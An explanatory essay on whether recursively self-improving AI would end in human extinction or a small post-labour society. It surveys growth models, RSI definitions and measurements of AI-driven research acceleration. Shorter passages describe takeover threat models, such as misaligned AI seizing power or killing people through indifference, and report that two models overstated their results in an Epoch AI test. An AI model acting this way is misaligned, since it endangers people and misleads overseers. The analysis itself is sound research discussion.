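# Would self-improving AI end in human extinction or in a smaller society without work?

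## What the question asks

Recursive self-improvement, or RSI, is a process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build still better ones. The idea is about sixty years old, but for most of that time few people outside philosophy, computing and science fiction paid it much attention. Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026) reported that by September 2026 several AI industry leaders had joined a call for a slower pace of AI development, out of fear that AI could slip out of human control.

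The claim at issue ties recursive self-improvement (RSI) to the end of human work. Full automation of labour would mean that machines can do every paid task, mental and physical, at least as well and as cheaply as people. Those tasks include AI research, so the machines could build better machines, which would be better still at that research. According to the claim, either the machines then escape human control and nobody survives, or a small number of people, far fewer than are alive today, live on what the machines produce. The second outcome would be a post-labour society, meaning one whose production no longer depends on human work.

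Either outcome would require several separate things to be true, and one of them gets only a single word in the most famous version of the argument.

### Good's argument

The British statistician I. J. Good (1966) gave the loop its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, a very rapid rise in machine ability that would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. The paper opens by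 stating that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

Most of this follows from Good's definition. A machine that beats people at every intellectual task also beats them at designing machines, so if people designed it, it can presumably design something better than itself. In the Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?*, Jonathan Zittrain, who teaches law and computer science at Harvard, mentions a sceptical complaint about such reasoning: when something holds "by definition", the premises may already assume the conclusion. The complaint is about half right for Good's argument. His definition implies one better machine but not an explosion, because the improvement could be arbitrarily small. If the best successor the machine could design were only a tenth of a percent more capable, every premise would still be true.

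The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, identified the missing assumption, which he calls the proportionality thesis. It holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He considers it the most crucial assumption in the argument and perhaps the best place for an opponent to attack. The thesis could fail if intelligence has an upper limit, if more intelligent systems are not better designers, or if returns diminish. Chalmers gives an example of diminishing returns in which a 10 percent gain in intelligence yields a 5 percent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. In that case, the machines would keep improving forever without an intelligence explosion, because their total gain would level off at about 21 percent.

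Others have argued over the same arithmetic. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) describes a system in which each generation improves by half as much as the last, so its intelligence never more than doubles. A reply, *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), points out that shrinking gains can still add up without limit, as in the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on. That is correct, but it only weakly supports the word "explosion", since the series needs 12,367 terms to pass 10. Whether repeated self-improvement leads to runaway growth depends on how fast the gains shrink and how long each round takes.

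Good himself had been more cautious in places. In an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he also wrote "unquestionably", yet a page or two later he allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, which would leave machines fantastically useful but mostly uninspired. He thought it "odds on" that no such ceiling exists, meaning more likely than not but not certain. He also noted that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, and proposed letting it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger. Chalmers uses the term "defeaters" for anything that stops a system from using a capacity it has, and he includes this kind of disinclination along with disasters and active prevention.

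In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2022) argues that we should put very little confidence in a strong feedback loop, because growth claims this large need far better evidence than their defenders have produced. One of his cautionary cases is world population, which rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. A famous model published in 1960 extended the growth curve to an infinite population in 2026, but growth slowed instead. AI research may behave differently, so the case is not a forecast, but it shows that the early part of a feedback process can reveal little about where the process ends.

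Good established only that there will be an intelligence explosion if each generation of machines improves enough on the last and arrives soon enough after it. He didn't measure the size of the improvements or the time between them, and in the 1960s nobody could have.

### Two senses of self-improvement

People have not settled on a meaning for "recursive self-improvement" (RSI). Tom Cunningham (2026), in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, traced the vocabulary of this debate from Good onwards and found that RSI is one of the few terms that caught on, while writers coined most of the others once and never used them again.

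Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses the term "very inclusively". He applies it whether humans still do almost all the work or AI does all of it, and whether an AI edits its own files or builds an entirely new system. The term also applies whether the gains explode, speed progress up by some fixed multiple, or quickly fizzle out. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses the term much more narrowly. Its *When AI builds itself* applies the term to an AI system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and adds that nobody has reached this point and that it is not inevitable.

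Whether RSI has already begun depends on the definition. As of May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. By September, according to Fortune, Claude was leading 26 percent of the company's model research and development, which meant completing most of a given task from a high-level prompt while people supervised. This is RSI by Ord's definition, but only progress towards it by Anthropic's. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark put the chance that a model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60 percent. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he describes a system that a person could tell to make a better version of itself, and that would then do so on its own.

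A third usage defines RSI by the shape of the growth curve. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found that some writers count any feedback from AI to AI development as RSI, some require full autonomy, and one requires super-exponential growth, in which the percentage growth rate itself keeps rising. METR decided to stop using RSI as a technical term and instead asks about self-sustaining acceleration, meaning AI progress that keeps speeding up even when the supply of people, chips and other outside inputs stops growing.

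This is a better question for the purpose because AI research could be fully autonomous without accelerating. In a laboratory with no human researchers, progress would not accelerate if each discovery were harder than the last by exactly as much as the machines had improved. Problems could also arise before research became either fully autonomous or accelerating. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times faster without changing the shape of the progress curve, each year would bring what would have taken human researchers a decade, and governments and safety researchers would have only that year to respond.

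It is simplest to keep "RSI" for the broad sense and to add "fully autonomous" wherever no person takes part.

### Extinction, fewer people, and loss of power

"The end of humanity" is an equally loose phrase, which can mean extinction or population reduction. Extinction means that no human being remains alive. Population reduction means a large and lasting fall in human numbers that leaves survivors. The difference between them is more than the number of survivors, because even a few million people could in principle become billions again.

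Population could fall through deaths on a huge scale, caused by violence or by the loss of food, medicine and power, or it could fall because people have fewer children. If each generation were half the size of the one before it, eight billion people would become one billion in three generations without anyone dying early. The two possibilities need separate answers. Whether AI could cause mass deaths depends on weapons, motives and supply chains, while whether it could cause a birth decline depends on families, incomes and what people want from their lives. The word "depopulation" can refer to either, so it is often unclear which one a speaker means.

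Loss of power is a separate outcome, because an AI takeover could leave the population as large as before. In a takeover, misaligned AI systems (systems pursuing aims that their developers did not intend and would reject) seize effectively all power from humans. According to Thorstad, the bad outcome that believers in an explosion predict is machines able to render humanity "extinct, impotent or irrelevant at will", and only the first of those words is about survival. Chalmers lists four options for people in a world of superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks): extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration. Isolation, in which people have little or no contact with the machines, and inferiority, in which they share a world with them as lesser beings, could both happen without anyone dying.

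Integration makes it harder to say how many humans remain. Chalmers uses the term for people enhancing their own brains or moving their minds onto computers, and he expects that anyone who wants to keep pace with the machines will probably have to give up the biological core entirely. If everyone did so, no biological humans would remain, but the former humans would deny that anything had gone extinct if they were conscious and still the same people. Chalmers considers whether they would be conscious, and whether they would be the same people, to be among the hardest questions in philosophy. The count of biological humans is the one that matters for questions about whether AI would kill people or lower births.

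### Why there are more than two outcomes

"Extinction or a small post-labour society" seems a poor list of the options. The second option combines the claim that production stops needing human labour with the claim that few people are left, and either could be true without the other. A society that lives off machines could have ten million members or ten billion. Machines that can feed everyone without human help make a large idle population easier to support, but whether anyone would choose to support it depends on politics and ownership.

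Good, who argued for the intelligence explosion, expected the end of work to come with a larger population. In his 1962 essay, he predicted that the machines would have to give useful political and economic advice to make up for the problems they had created, including unemployment caused by efficient robots and overpopulation caused by the elimination of disease. He may have been as wrong about population as he was about the date, which he guessed would be 1978.

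The self-improvement loop may also be too weak to produce either outcome. Anthropic describes three possible futures. In the first, progress stalls while the world absorbs the AI it already has. In the second, gains keep compounding, but people still set research directions and judge results. In the third, AI systems build their own successors. Anthropic thinks a stall is unlikely because every ability it can measure is still improving along its past trend. This is evidence against a stall, but it comes from a company that sells the technology, and Thorstad's population example shows that growth can follow a steady trend before it slows.

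The question needs a time frame because one outcome could follow the other. A small society without work might last for a century and then die out or lose control of its machines. A large one might shrink slowly for reasons that have little to do with AI.

### The chain of questions

It seems that automating labour must start the self-improvement loop, since AI research is a form of labour. Software engineers and AI researchers may be among the first workers machines can replace, in which case the loop would begin long before machines can lay bricks or nurse the sick.

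Whether the loop then accelerates depends on whether the gain from each round of improvement outweighs the added difficulty of the next. Even without an explosion, machines could take over all paid work through decades of ordinary progress, which would still leave the question of how people are to live without wages.

The answer depends partly on whether AI can operate without people. AI runs on electricity, chips and buildings, and human workers still supply and maintain all of them. An AI system that killed those workers too early would cut off its own power. Even an AI that succeeds in the laboratory may still need them. Anthropic cautions that recursive improvement alone does not imply an immediate change in industrial production, though it expects that capable robots might follow quickly.

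Control of the machines could rest with the public through its governments, with a small group of owners (people, firms or states), or with no human at all. Faster progress affects who ends up in control because it gives people less time to notice and correct mistakes, but slow progress could also leave control in very few hands.

The question of human numbers arises only after these, and it takes a different form on each branch. If AI is misaligned, the question is whether the machines would kill people, deliberately or as a side effect, and whether they could reach everyone. Chalmers thought indifference might be enough to end humanity, because people could not expect to survive in the long run if a powerful system valued scientific progress and was neutral about human existence. If a few owners control the machines, the question is whether they would support a population whose work they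 no longer need, neglect it, or try to get rid of it. If people keep control and share what the machines produce, the population could still shrink or grow, depending on how many children they choose to have.

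## Whether automating all labour would start self-improvement

By definition, full automation of labour covers every kind of work, including AI research. Machines could therefore invent training methods, write the code, run the experiments and decide which experiments are worth running. But people would not have to hand the research over to them, and the definition doesn't specify which work machines would take over first.

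### Research that machines could do, and research they actually do

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call research "automatable" when AI on its own can improve technology at least as much as human researchers can, at the same cost. They add that people could still hold the research jobs at that point if the technology spreads slowly or regulation keeps them there.

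Cost is probably the least durable of the barriers. A machine that matches a good researcher but costs ten times the researcher's salary to run would find few buyers. However, *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, estimates that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a tenfold disadvantage disappears in about twenty months. But that estimate is for a fixed workload. A better machine researcher might need far more computing than today's models, so the barrier could return with each new generation.

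Governments could block automation more firmly, for example by requiring a person to approve every change to a model. Cunningham and colleagues describe less direct political obstacles. In the United States, developers cancelled at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition.

Chief scientists and co-founders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed a statement, which Clark reprinted in his newsletter, asking the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Anthropic expects it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. That condition is hard to meet because, as Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* points out, the first company to automate its research stands to gain a decisive advantage. Keeping people in the work also holds it back more as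 the machines get faster. At Anthropic, human code review has already become a bottleneck, since Claude writes code faster than people can read it. Voluntary restraint therefore seems likely to last only if rivals accept the same limits.

A machine that is only as good as a human researcher would be enough to start self-improvement, because a company can copy it. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that sustaining Moore's law (the steady growth in the power of computer chips) takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Training that many more people takes years. A company might be able to run about 20 times as many copies of a machine researcher within hours if it diverted computing power from other uses, or within weeks if it had to install new hardware. The copies would still have to wait for their experiments to finish, so having 20 times as many researchers would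 not make progress 20 times as fast.

### Which work machines take over first

Much of AI research is software engineering, which AI already does well. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* describes the work as largely optimising complex software, designing and testing training experiments, and building interfaces. AI companies also have a motive to automate their own work first. *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* (2025) argues that every company serious about winning the race is trying to automate AI research, and that these companies have little reason for now to automate anything else, except to raise or earn money.

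The record so far fits this order. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. By contrast, Claude went from writing a few percent of Anthropic's merged code to writing most of it within about fifteen months. If things continue this way, self-improvement would come first and help to automate the rest of the economy, so the original claim has cause and effect reversed.

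Other work could be automated before research if research needs something that most jobs do not. Genewein and colleagues describe a "cognitive industrialization", in which today's AI abilities become a cheap, standard commodity. If costs fell fourfold each year, the rate they use, a workload that costs $1 billion today would cost about $15,000 in eight years. This could happen even if the best models stopped improving, and machines could then do much office work while people kept doing the research.

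One reason AI might not automate research is what the same paper calls the abstraction barrier, the hypothesis that systems trained on human concepts cannot form fundamentally new ones. According to the paper, a modern model trained only on science from before Newton probably could not reason its way to general relativity. AI systems have found faster ways to multiply matrices, and have proved that a solution to the equations of fluid flow can become infinite in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. These results are original, but they answer questions that people had already posed, using concepts people had already defined, so they don't settle whether AI can form fundamentally new concepts.

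The barrier may also matter less for AI research than for physics. Anthropic argues that new paradigms in AI arrive years apart and most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, an AI that never had a deep new idea could still do most of the work that improves AI.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

In a model by Cunningham and colleagues, either kind of automation could go ahead without the other. They divide AI ability into a narrow capability for improving algorithms and a broad capability for producing goods and services. Better algorithms raise both, but only the narrow capability leads to further improvements in algorithms, so the broad capability has no effect on whether self-improvement speeds up.

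An AI could therefore keep getting better at making AI training efficient while improving only slowly at managing a hotel or negotiating a contract. This would happen if the wider tasks depended on data that is hard to get, so that each further gain in algorithms added less to broad capability than the one before. The paper expresses this with a "superelasticity", the percentage change in broad capability's responsiveness to better algorithms when the algorithms improve by one percent. If it is negative enough, only the narrow capability of making training efficient accelerates.

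The reverse can happen because broad capability comes from chips and data as well as algorithms, and human researchers can keep improving the algorithms. In a fuller version of the model, capable machines raise economic output, the extra output pays for more chips and data, and those make the machines more capable again. No AI has to do any research in this cycle. A society could in principle automate most of its jobs this way and still employ people to design its machines.

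Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration in narrow capability is more likely in the near term. They expect it in tasks whose answers a computer can easily check, such as software, games and mathematics, with much slower progress in messier work. They admit that dividing narrow from broad capability so cleanly is a strong simplification. For instance, a narrow system might discover an algorithm that lets AI learn new jobs from very few examples, which would quickly make the gains broad.

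Machines that can do every paid task can also do the work of improving AI, so the distinction between these two capabilities matters only before full automation. But self-improvement may have its most important effects during that period.

### Three routes to self-improvement

So far, "AI research" has meant writing better programs. Genewein and colleagues call this the narrowest form of RSI and describe three routes by analogy with how humans became more capable.

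Improvements to an AI's code and design are the counterpart of genetic evolution in humans. AI systems could improve their successors' architecture and training methods, the chips they run on and the factories that make those chips. These improvements may matter much more for machines than genetic evolution did for us, because humans could change their genes only over many generations, while an AI has quick and precise access to its own code.

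Better data corresponds to culture. An AI can use a lot of computing power to solve a hard problem and keep the result, such as a proof, a software tool or a worked solution, and a later AI can learn from it without repeating the work. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, reached superhuman strength at chess, Go and shogi this way. It searched ahead to find better moves than its neural network first suggested, trained the network on those moves, and repeated the process without changing its basic design.

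Through the data route, automating ordinary jobs could start the loop even if every AI researcher were still human. A machine that does legal or engineering work also produces worked answers, and a company could train the next model on them. The company would need to tell good answers from bad, since there is some evidence that models trained naively on their own output stop improving or get worse. This is hard because few jobs have as clear a score as a board game. Genewein and colleagues call the general form of this difficulty the evaluation problem and consider it one of the most plausible practical barriers to self-improvement.

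Cooperation among many AI agents corresponds to the division of labour among people. Einstein could not have worked out general relativity if he had also had to grow his own food. If AI agents save resources by specialising, they can use the savings to run more agents, which can specialise further. This is the most speculative route. Specialisation among today's agents is often superficial, since most are copies of one general model with different instructions, and much of the benefit of using them together comes from working in parallel rather than from specialising.

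### How far machines do AI research now

By the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic concedes that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), who works at METR, estimated what the increase implies for research as a whole. Assuming that the code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025, he concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. Some of his colleagues disagree, and his estimate depends heavily on the assumption about conciseness. If coding agents use twice as many lines for the same job, the real gain in code is fourfold.

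Claude does best when someone else has set the goal and a computer can score the result. In one of Anthropic's standard tests, Claude has to speed up code that trains a small AI. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

Anthropic also gave a team of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 percent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written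 the scoring rules. The result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol handled the later stages of training for a smaller model, Luna, from a fairly vague prompt.

Judgement is harder to measure. Anthropic deliberately picked 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the human's 64 percent of the time. Picking moments at which the human had chosen badly favoured Claude. On 127 other moments, where the human's next move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time.

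Outside researchers have found much weaker results when AI has to supply the idea as well as do the work. In a test described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), the research group Epoch AI chose a training technique that human researchers had recently published, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. It then asked models that had never seen the technique to invent something equally good. Even with experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are little evidence that they could have invented it.

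In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues tried a "shadow evaluation", which they summarise in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. They gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers by human researchers. Each agent had six days, web access, a $3,000 budget and computing credits. The researchers who wrote those papers then graded the agents' work as conference reviewers would. They rejected both of the agents' papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, according to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*.

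The agents read the literature, set up their computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments without help, but they were bad at deciding which idea deserved a week of work and at noticing when an approach had failed. Their own review tools flagged many of the faults that the human graders later found, but the agents mostly failed to fix them and relied too much on the most lenient tool. Neither agent used even half its budget, and one declared itself finished seven hours early. Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders had already answered the same questions, which may have made them harsher. But scores of 1 and 2 out of 6 are low even allowing for harsh marking.

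These tests don't measure how much AI speeds up a whole company. METR spent about eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models on a combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. People still directed the research and used the models mainly as assistants, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role.

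The finding has some weaknesses. It covers one company, and the index measures progress on what METR calls "well specified tasks", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make the work harder to check, but says that publishing the details could show other companies how to go faster. That is a reasonable motive, but outsiders still have to trust METR's judgement.

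### Why the findings point in different directions

An AI that is a poor researcher can still make good researchers much faster. Epoch AI and Kirgis and colleagues removed people from the work, while METR studied a company full of experts who choose the problems, throw out bad results and give the machines the tasks that machines do well. Epoch AI has divided AI research into more than sixty tasks and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. AI can greatly speed up some of these tasks and fail completely at others. If machines do 45 percent of the work twelve times faster and people do the rest at the old pace, the whole process goes about 1.7 times faster, but without the people it might produce nothing of value.

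The kind of task matters too. Claude's 52-fold speed-up and its 97 percent on the safety problem both came from tests with a score that the agents could try to raise. The shadow evaluation had no such score, so the agents had to judge the quality of their own work. A score isn't always enough, though. In Epoch AI's test, the models could measure their progress but still did badly when they needed a new idea. METR's figure comes from well-specified tasks, so some of the acceleration at Anthropic may be of the narrow kind, and the models' ability to do open-ended research may have grown more slowly.

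People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model told METR that it made them about 12 times as productive, far more than the measured change in the company's progress. In a METR (2026) trial of experienced software developers, early-2025 AI tools made tasks take 19 percent longer. In a later round, newer tools appeared to cut task time by 18 percent for returning developers and 4 percent for new recruits, but both results were also consistent with no effect. METR thinks the true gain could be much higher, because the developers and tasks that benefit most from AI tended to drop out of the experiment.

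Even an accurate report of time saved can overstate how much AI helps research. A researcher might use AI to quickly build an interactive display of data that would have taken days by hand, but if the display is only mildly useful and nobody would have built it otherwise, the research has hardly advanced. METR (2026) therefore designed a survey of 349 technical workers to measure how much more value they created with AI, rather than how much faster they worked.

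Finally, the studies covered different models. Kirgis and colleagues mainly used Claude Opus 4.8, a publicly available model, while the staff METR interviewed were using unreleased models, some of which had finished training only in September or October. The unreleased models might do better in the outside tests.

The findings suggest that machines now do much of the engineering in AI research and speed up the work of at least one leading company, but cannot yet do the research alone. Self-improvement has therefore started long before machines can do all labour.

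### When machines might do all of the research

METR's assessment had a large effect on forecasts. The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario it published in April 2025 in which AI automates its own development in 2027. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimates from METR's figures that AI is making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times faster than its historical rate. METR had guessed that overall progress had about doubled and that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration, which gives 2 to the power 0.8, or about 1.7. Making each employee 1.7 times as productive would speed up progress by less than this, because research also depends on other inputs, such as computing power, that have not grown to match.

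The group's main milestone is the "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather have AI alone than the world's best human researchers without AI. All its members now expect this to arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows progress. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. In their view, AI would take over AI research first and the rest of office work soon afterwards, perhaps within months.

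They reached the 2027 date by several methods. Extending recent trends in a straight line or a simple curve gives dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. Their full model gives February 2027 if they keep only the runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up today. The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because most of the methods rely on data from the same company, some of it self-reported.

The group revises its forecasts a lot when new evidence arrives. In December 2025 it put superintelligence in 2034, as The Independent reported in *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'*. In Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, the project's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his middle estimate for full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. Superintelligence and full automation of coding are different milestones, so these dates are not strictly comparable.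 In August the group's dates barely changed, and in November they jumped forward. Even its most aggressive forecast in August gave less than a 4 percent chance to a speed-up as large as the one it now infers. That surprise is a reason to expect faster progress, but also to trust the model less, especially as the group has not been able to establish where the model went wrong.

The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, also expects rapid progress but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. He thinks some people treat superintelligence in 2027 as the most likely outcome when it is only a real possibility. Much of the disagreement depends on whether research judgement will keep improving as coding has. Anthropic suspects it will, because AI eventually learned other skills that once seemed out of reach, such as explaining why a joke is funny.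 If judgement does not keep improving, companies could still get faster for years but would need people to tell the machines what to work on.

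## When the feedback loop speeds up and when it fades

The loop speeds up if the gain from each round outweighs the added difficulty of the next, and fades if it doesn't. Economists model problems like this with a small family of equations, and in the simplest one the outcome depends on a single exponent.

### Growth as a power of current ability

Let A stand for the ability of AI systems. Ord starts from an equation that much of the recent literature uses:

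dA/dt = kA^r

Here dA/dt is the speed at which A rises, k is a constant, and the exponent r sets how strongly that speed depends on current ability. If r is 0, current ability makes no difference and A rises at a constant speed. If r is 1, doubling A doubles the speed of improvement, so growth is exponential and every doubling takes the same time.

Each doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. This multiplier is 0.87 when r is 1.2, so doublings get quicker, and 1.15 when r is 0.8, so they get slower. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes six months.

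| r | Second doubling | Sixth doubling | Time to a thousandfold gain | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6.9 months | 12 months | 10.1 years | Growth continues but keeps slowing |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years | Steady exponential growth |
| 1.2 | 5.2 months | 3 months | 2.9 years | A becomes infinite after 3.9 years |

When r is above 1, the doubling times shrink fast enough that infinitely many of them fit into a finite period. Mathematicians call the end of that period a singularity. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects intelligence to actually become infinite. Something outside the equation, such as a physical limit, must take over before that date. The equation could still describe a long stretch of growth well before then.

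The three cases are hard to tell apart early on. The first two doublings take 11.2 months when r is 1.2 and 12.9 months when r is 0.8, a gap that noisy measurements of AI could easily hide.

### Crowded research and harder ideas

The equation leaves out the researchers. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones put them in:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

L is the number of researchers and δ is how productive each one is. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for crowding, because people working at the same time duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate. If λ is 0.5, it takes four times as many researchers to double the speed of progress. The exponent β, which is above 0, accounts for ideas getting harder to find once people have found the easy ones.

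With a fixed number of researchers, the exponent on A is below 1, so growth slows. This matches the history of ordinary technology. Cunningham and colleagues cite studies of industries from agriculture to semiconductors in which steady progress took an ever larger research effort. Technology still grew exponentially, which Jones attributed to growth in the population and, with it, the supply of researchers.

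AI could increase the number of researchers, as population growth did. Suppose all the researchers are programs running on a fixed stock of chips, and let A measure how efficiently they run. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many researchers, so L is proportional to A. Substituting this into Jones's equation changes the exponent on A to 1 + λ − β. This exponent is the r of the simpler equation, and it is above 1 exactly when λ is larger than β. With λ at 0.6, progress speeds up if β is 0.4, which makes r 1.2, and fades if β is 0.8, which makes r 0.8.

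In this version, the number of AI researchers grows but their intelligence stays the same. Ord calls this a "labour explosion" and regards it as something of a lower bound, since the AI could also work on making itself more intelligent. That is fair, but the model also makes assumptions that favour rapid growth, namely that there are no human researchers left to wait for and that research needs only labour.

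Nobody can observe λ and β directly, but we can estimate their ratio from past data. If progress was steady, the boost from more researchers (λ times their growth rate) must have cancelled the drag from harder ideas (β times the growth rate of efficiency). So λ divided by β equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, calls this ratio r, but it is a different number from Ord's exponent, which is also called r. Both pass 1 at the same point. If efficiency and research inputs both triple every year, the ratio is 1 and the loop is exactly at the threshold between speeding up and fading.

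### Every round takes time

In all these equations, even the smallest gain in ability instantly helps produce the next one. Real AI improves in steps, because a new model can't contribute until someone has designed it, trained it and put it to work. Ord calls the time one trip around the loop takes the "generation time". He shows that including it in the equations makes a singularity much harder to reach.

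If each round of a loop adds the square of current ability, and ability starts at 1, the outcome depends on when the gains arrive. In the continuous version, where r is 2, ability becomes infinite after the time one round would have taken. If the gains arrive only at the end of each round, ability goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million. This growth is faster than any exponential, but ability is still finite after any number of rounds because each round adds a finite amount. With six-month rounds, ability reaches 3.3 million after two and a half years.

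A singularity therefore needs infinitely many rounds in a finite time. In 1985, Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, described how this might happen. Suppose machines do the research that keeps computer speeds doubling, and the first doubling takes two years. The machine researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that half a year, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would take four years in total.

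Ord's condition for a singularity is that the rounds must shorten quickly enough for their total time to be finite. If they took 1 year, 1/2 a year, 1/3 of a year and so on, the total time would grow without limit, and no gain per round, however large, would produce a singularity. The gains can even get smaller, provided their total has no limit.

Generation times probably can't shrink towards zero for long. If no round in Solomonoff's series could take less than a month, computers would be 64 times as fast as at the start after four years, when the original series reaches infinity. Their speed would by then be doubling every month, or growing about 4,000-fold a year, but this is exponential growth with no singularity.

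Ord thinks a floor of this kind is particularly likely. An AI can rewrite the software wrapped around a model in seconds, but better pretraining (the first and largest stage of training, on huge amounts of text) takes months, and a successor to the machines that print today's best chips could take decades. The quick loops would soon run out of improvements if the slow ones stopped improving. He sketches an explosion that begins at the exponential pace set by human researchers and accelerates as AI takes over the work. It settles into a faster exponential once generation times stop shrinking, and finally levels off. The limits of silicon chips, neural networks or training data might set that ceiling, far below the limits of intelligence.

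The difference between a singularity and a 4,000-fold annual improvement would hardly matter to anyone living through either, but it matters more when interpreting the evidence. Monthly growth in some measure of AI could rise from 10 percent to 20 and then 30, and continue in that pattern forever without a singularity, though many people would conclude that one was coming. Ord suggests that governments might require AI companies to report their generation times.

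### Whether the loop is strong enough now

Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out whether AI has passed the threshold at which acceleration sustains itself without growth in outside inputs. In their model, this happens when the product of three quantities is greater than 1.

One is the return to research, the ratio of growth rates described above. They estimate that algorithmic efficiency (how little computing power it takes to train a model of a given ability) and research effort have both tripled each year. This gives a return of 1, so doubling research effort eventually doubles efficiency.

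They also need to know how much efficiency gains improve the models. They measure this with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark scores into one scale. By their figures, doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 ECI points.

The remaining quantity is how much each extra point adds to research effort. They found almost no direct evidence for it, so they calculated how large it would have to be for the loop to sustain itself. Those 4.5 points would have to at least double research effort, which is roughly 15 percent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 percent more productive.

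They estimated the actual figure from a survey in which Anthropic engineers said that Claude made them about four times as productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave engineers no clear benefit. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point. The product of the three quantities is then about 0.56, so the loop would fade unless outside inputs kept growing.

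A loop too weak to sustain itself can still speed up progress a great deal. If the product stayed at 0.56, algorithmic efficiency would eventually grow about 2.3 times as fast as it would with the same outside inputs and no loop. At 0.8, it would grow five times as fast.

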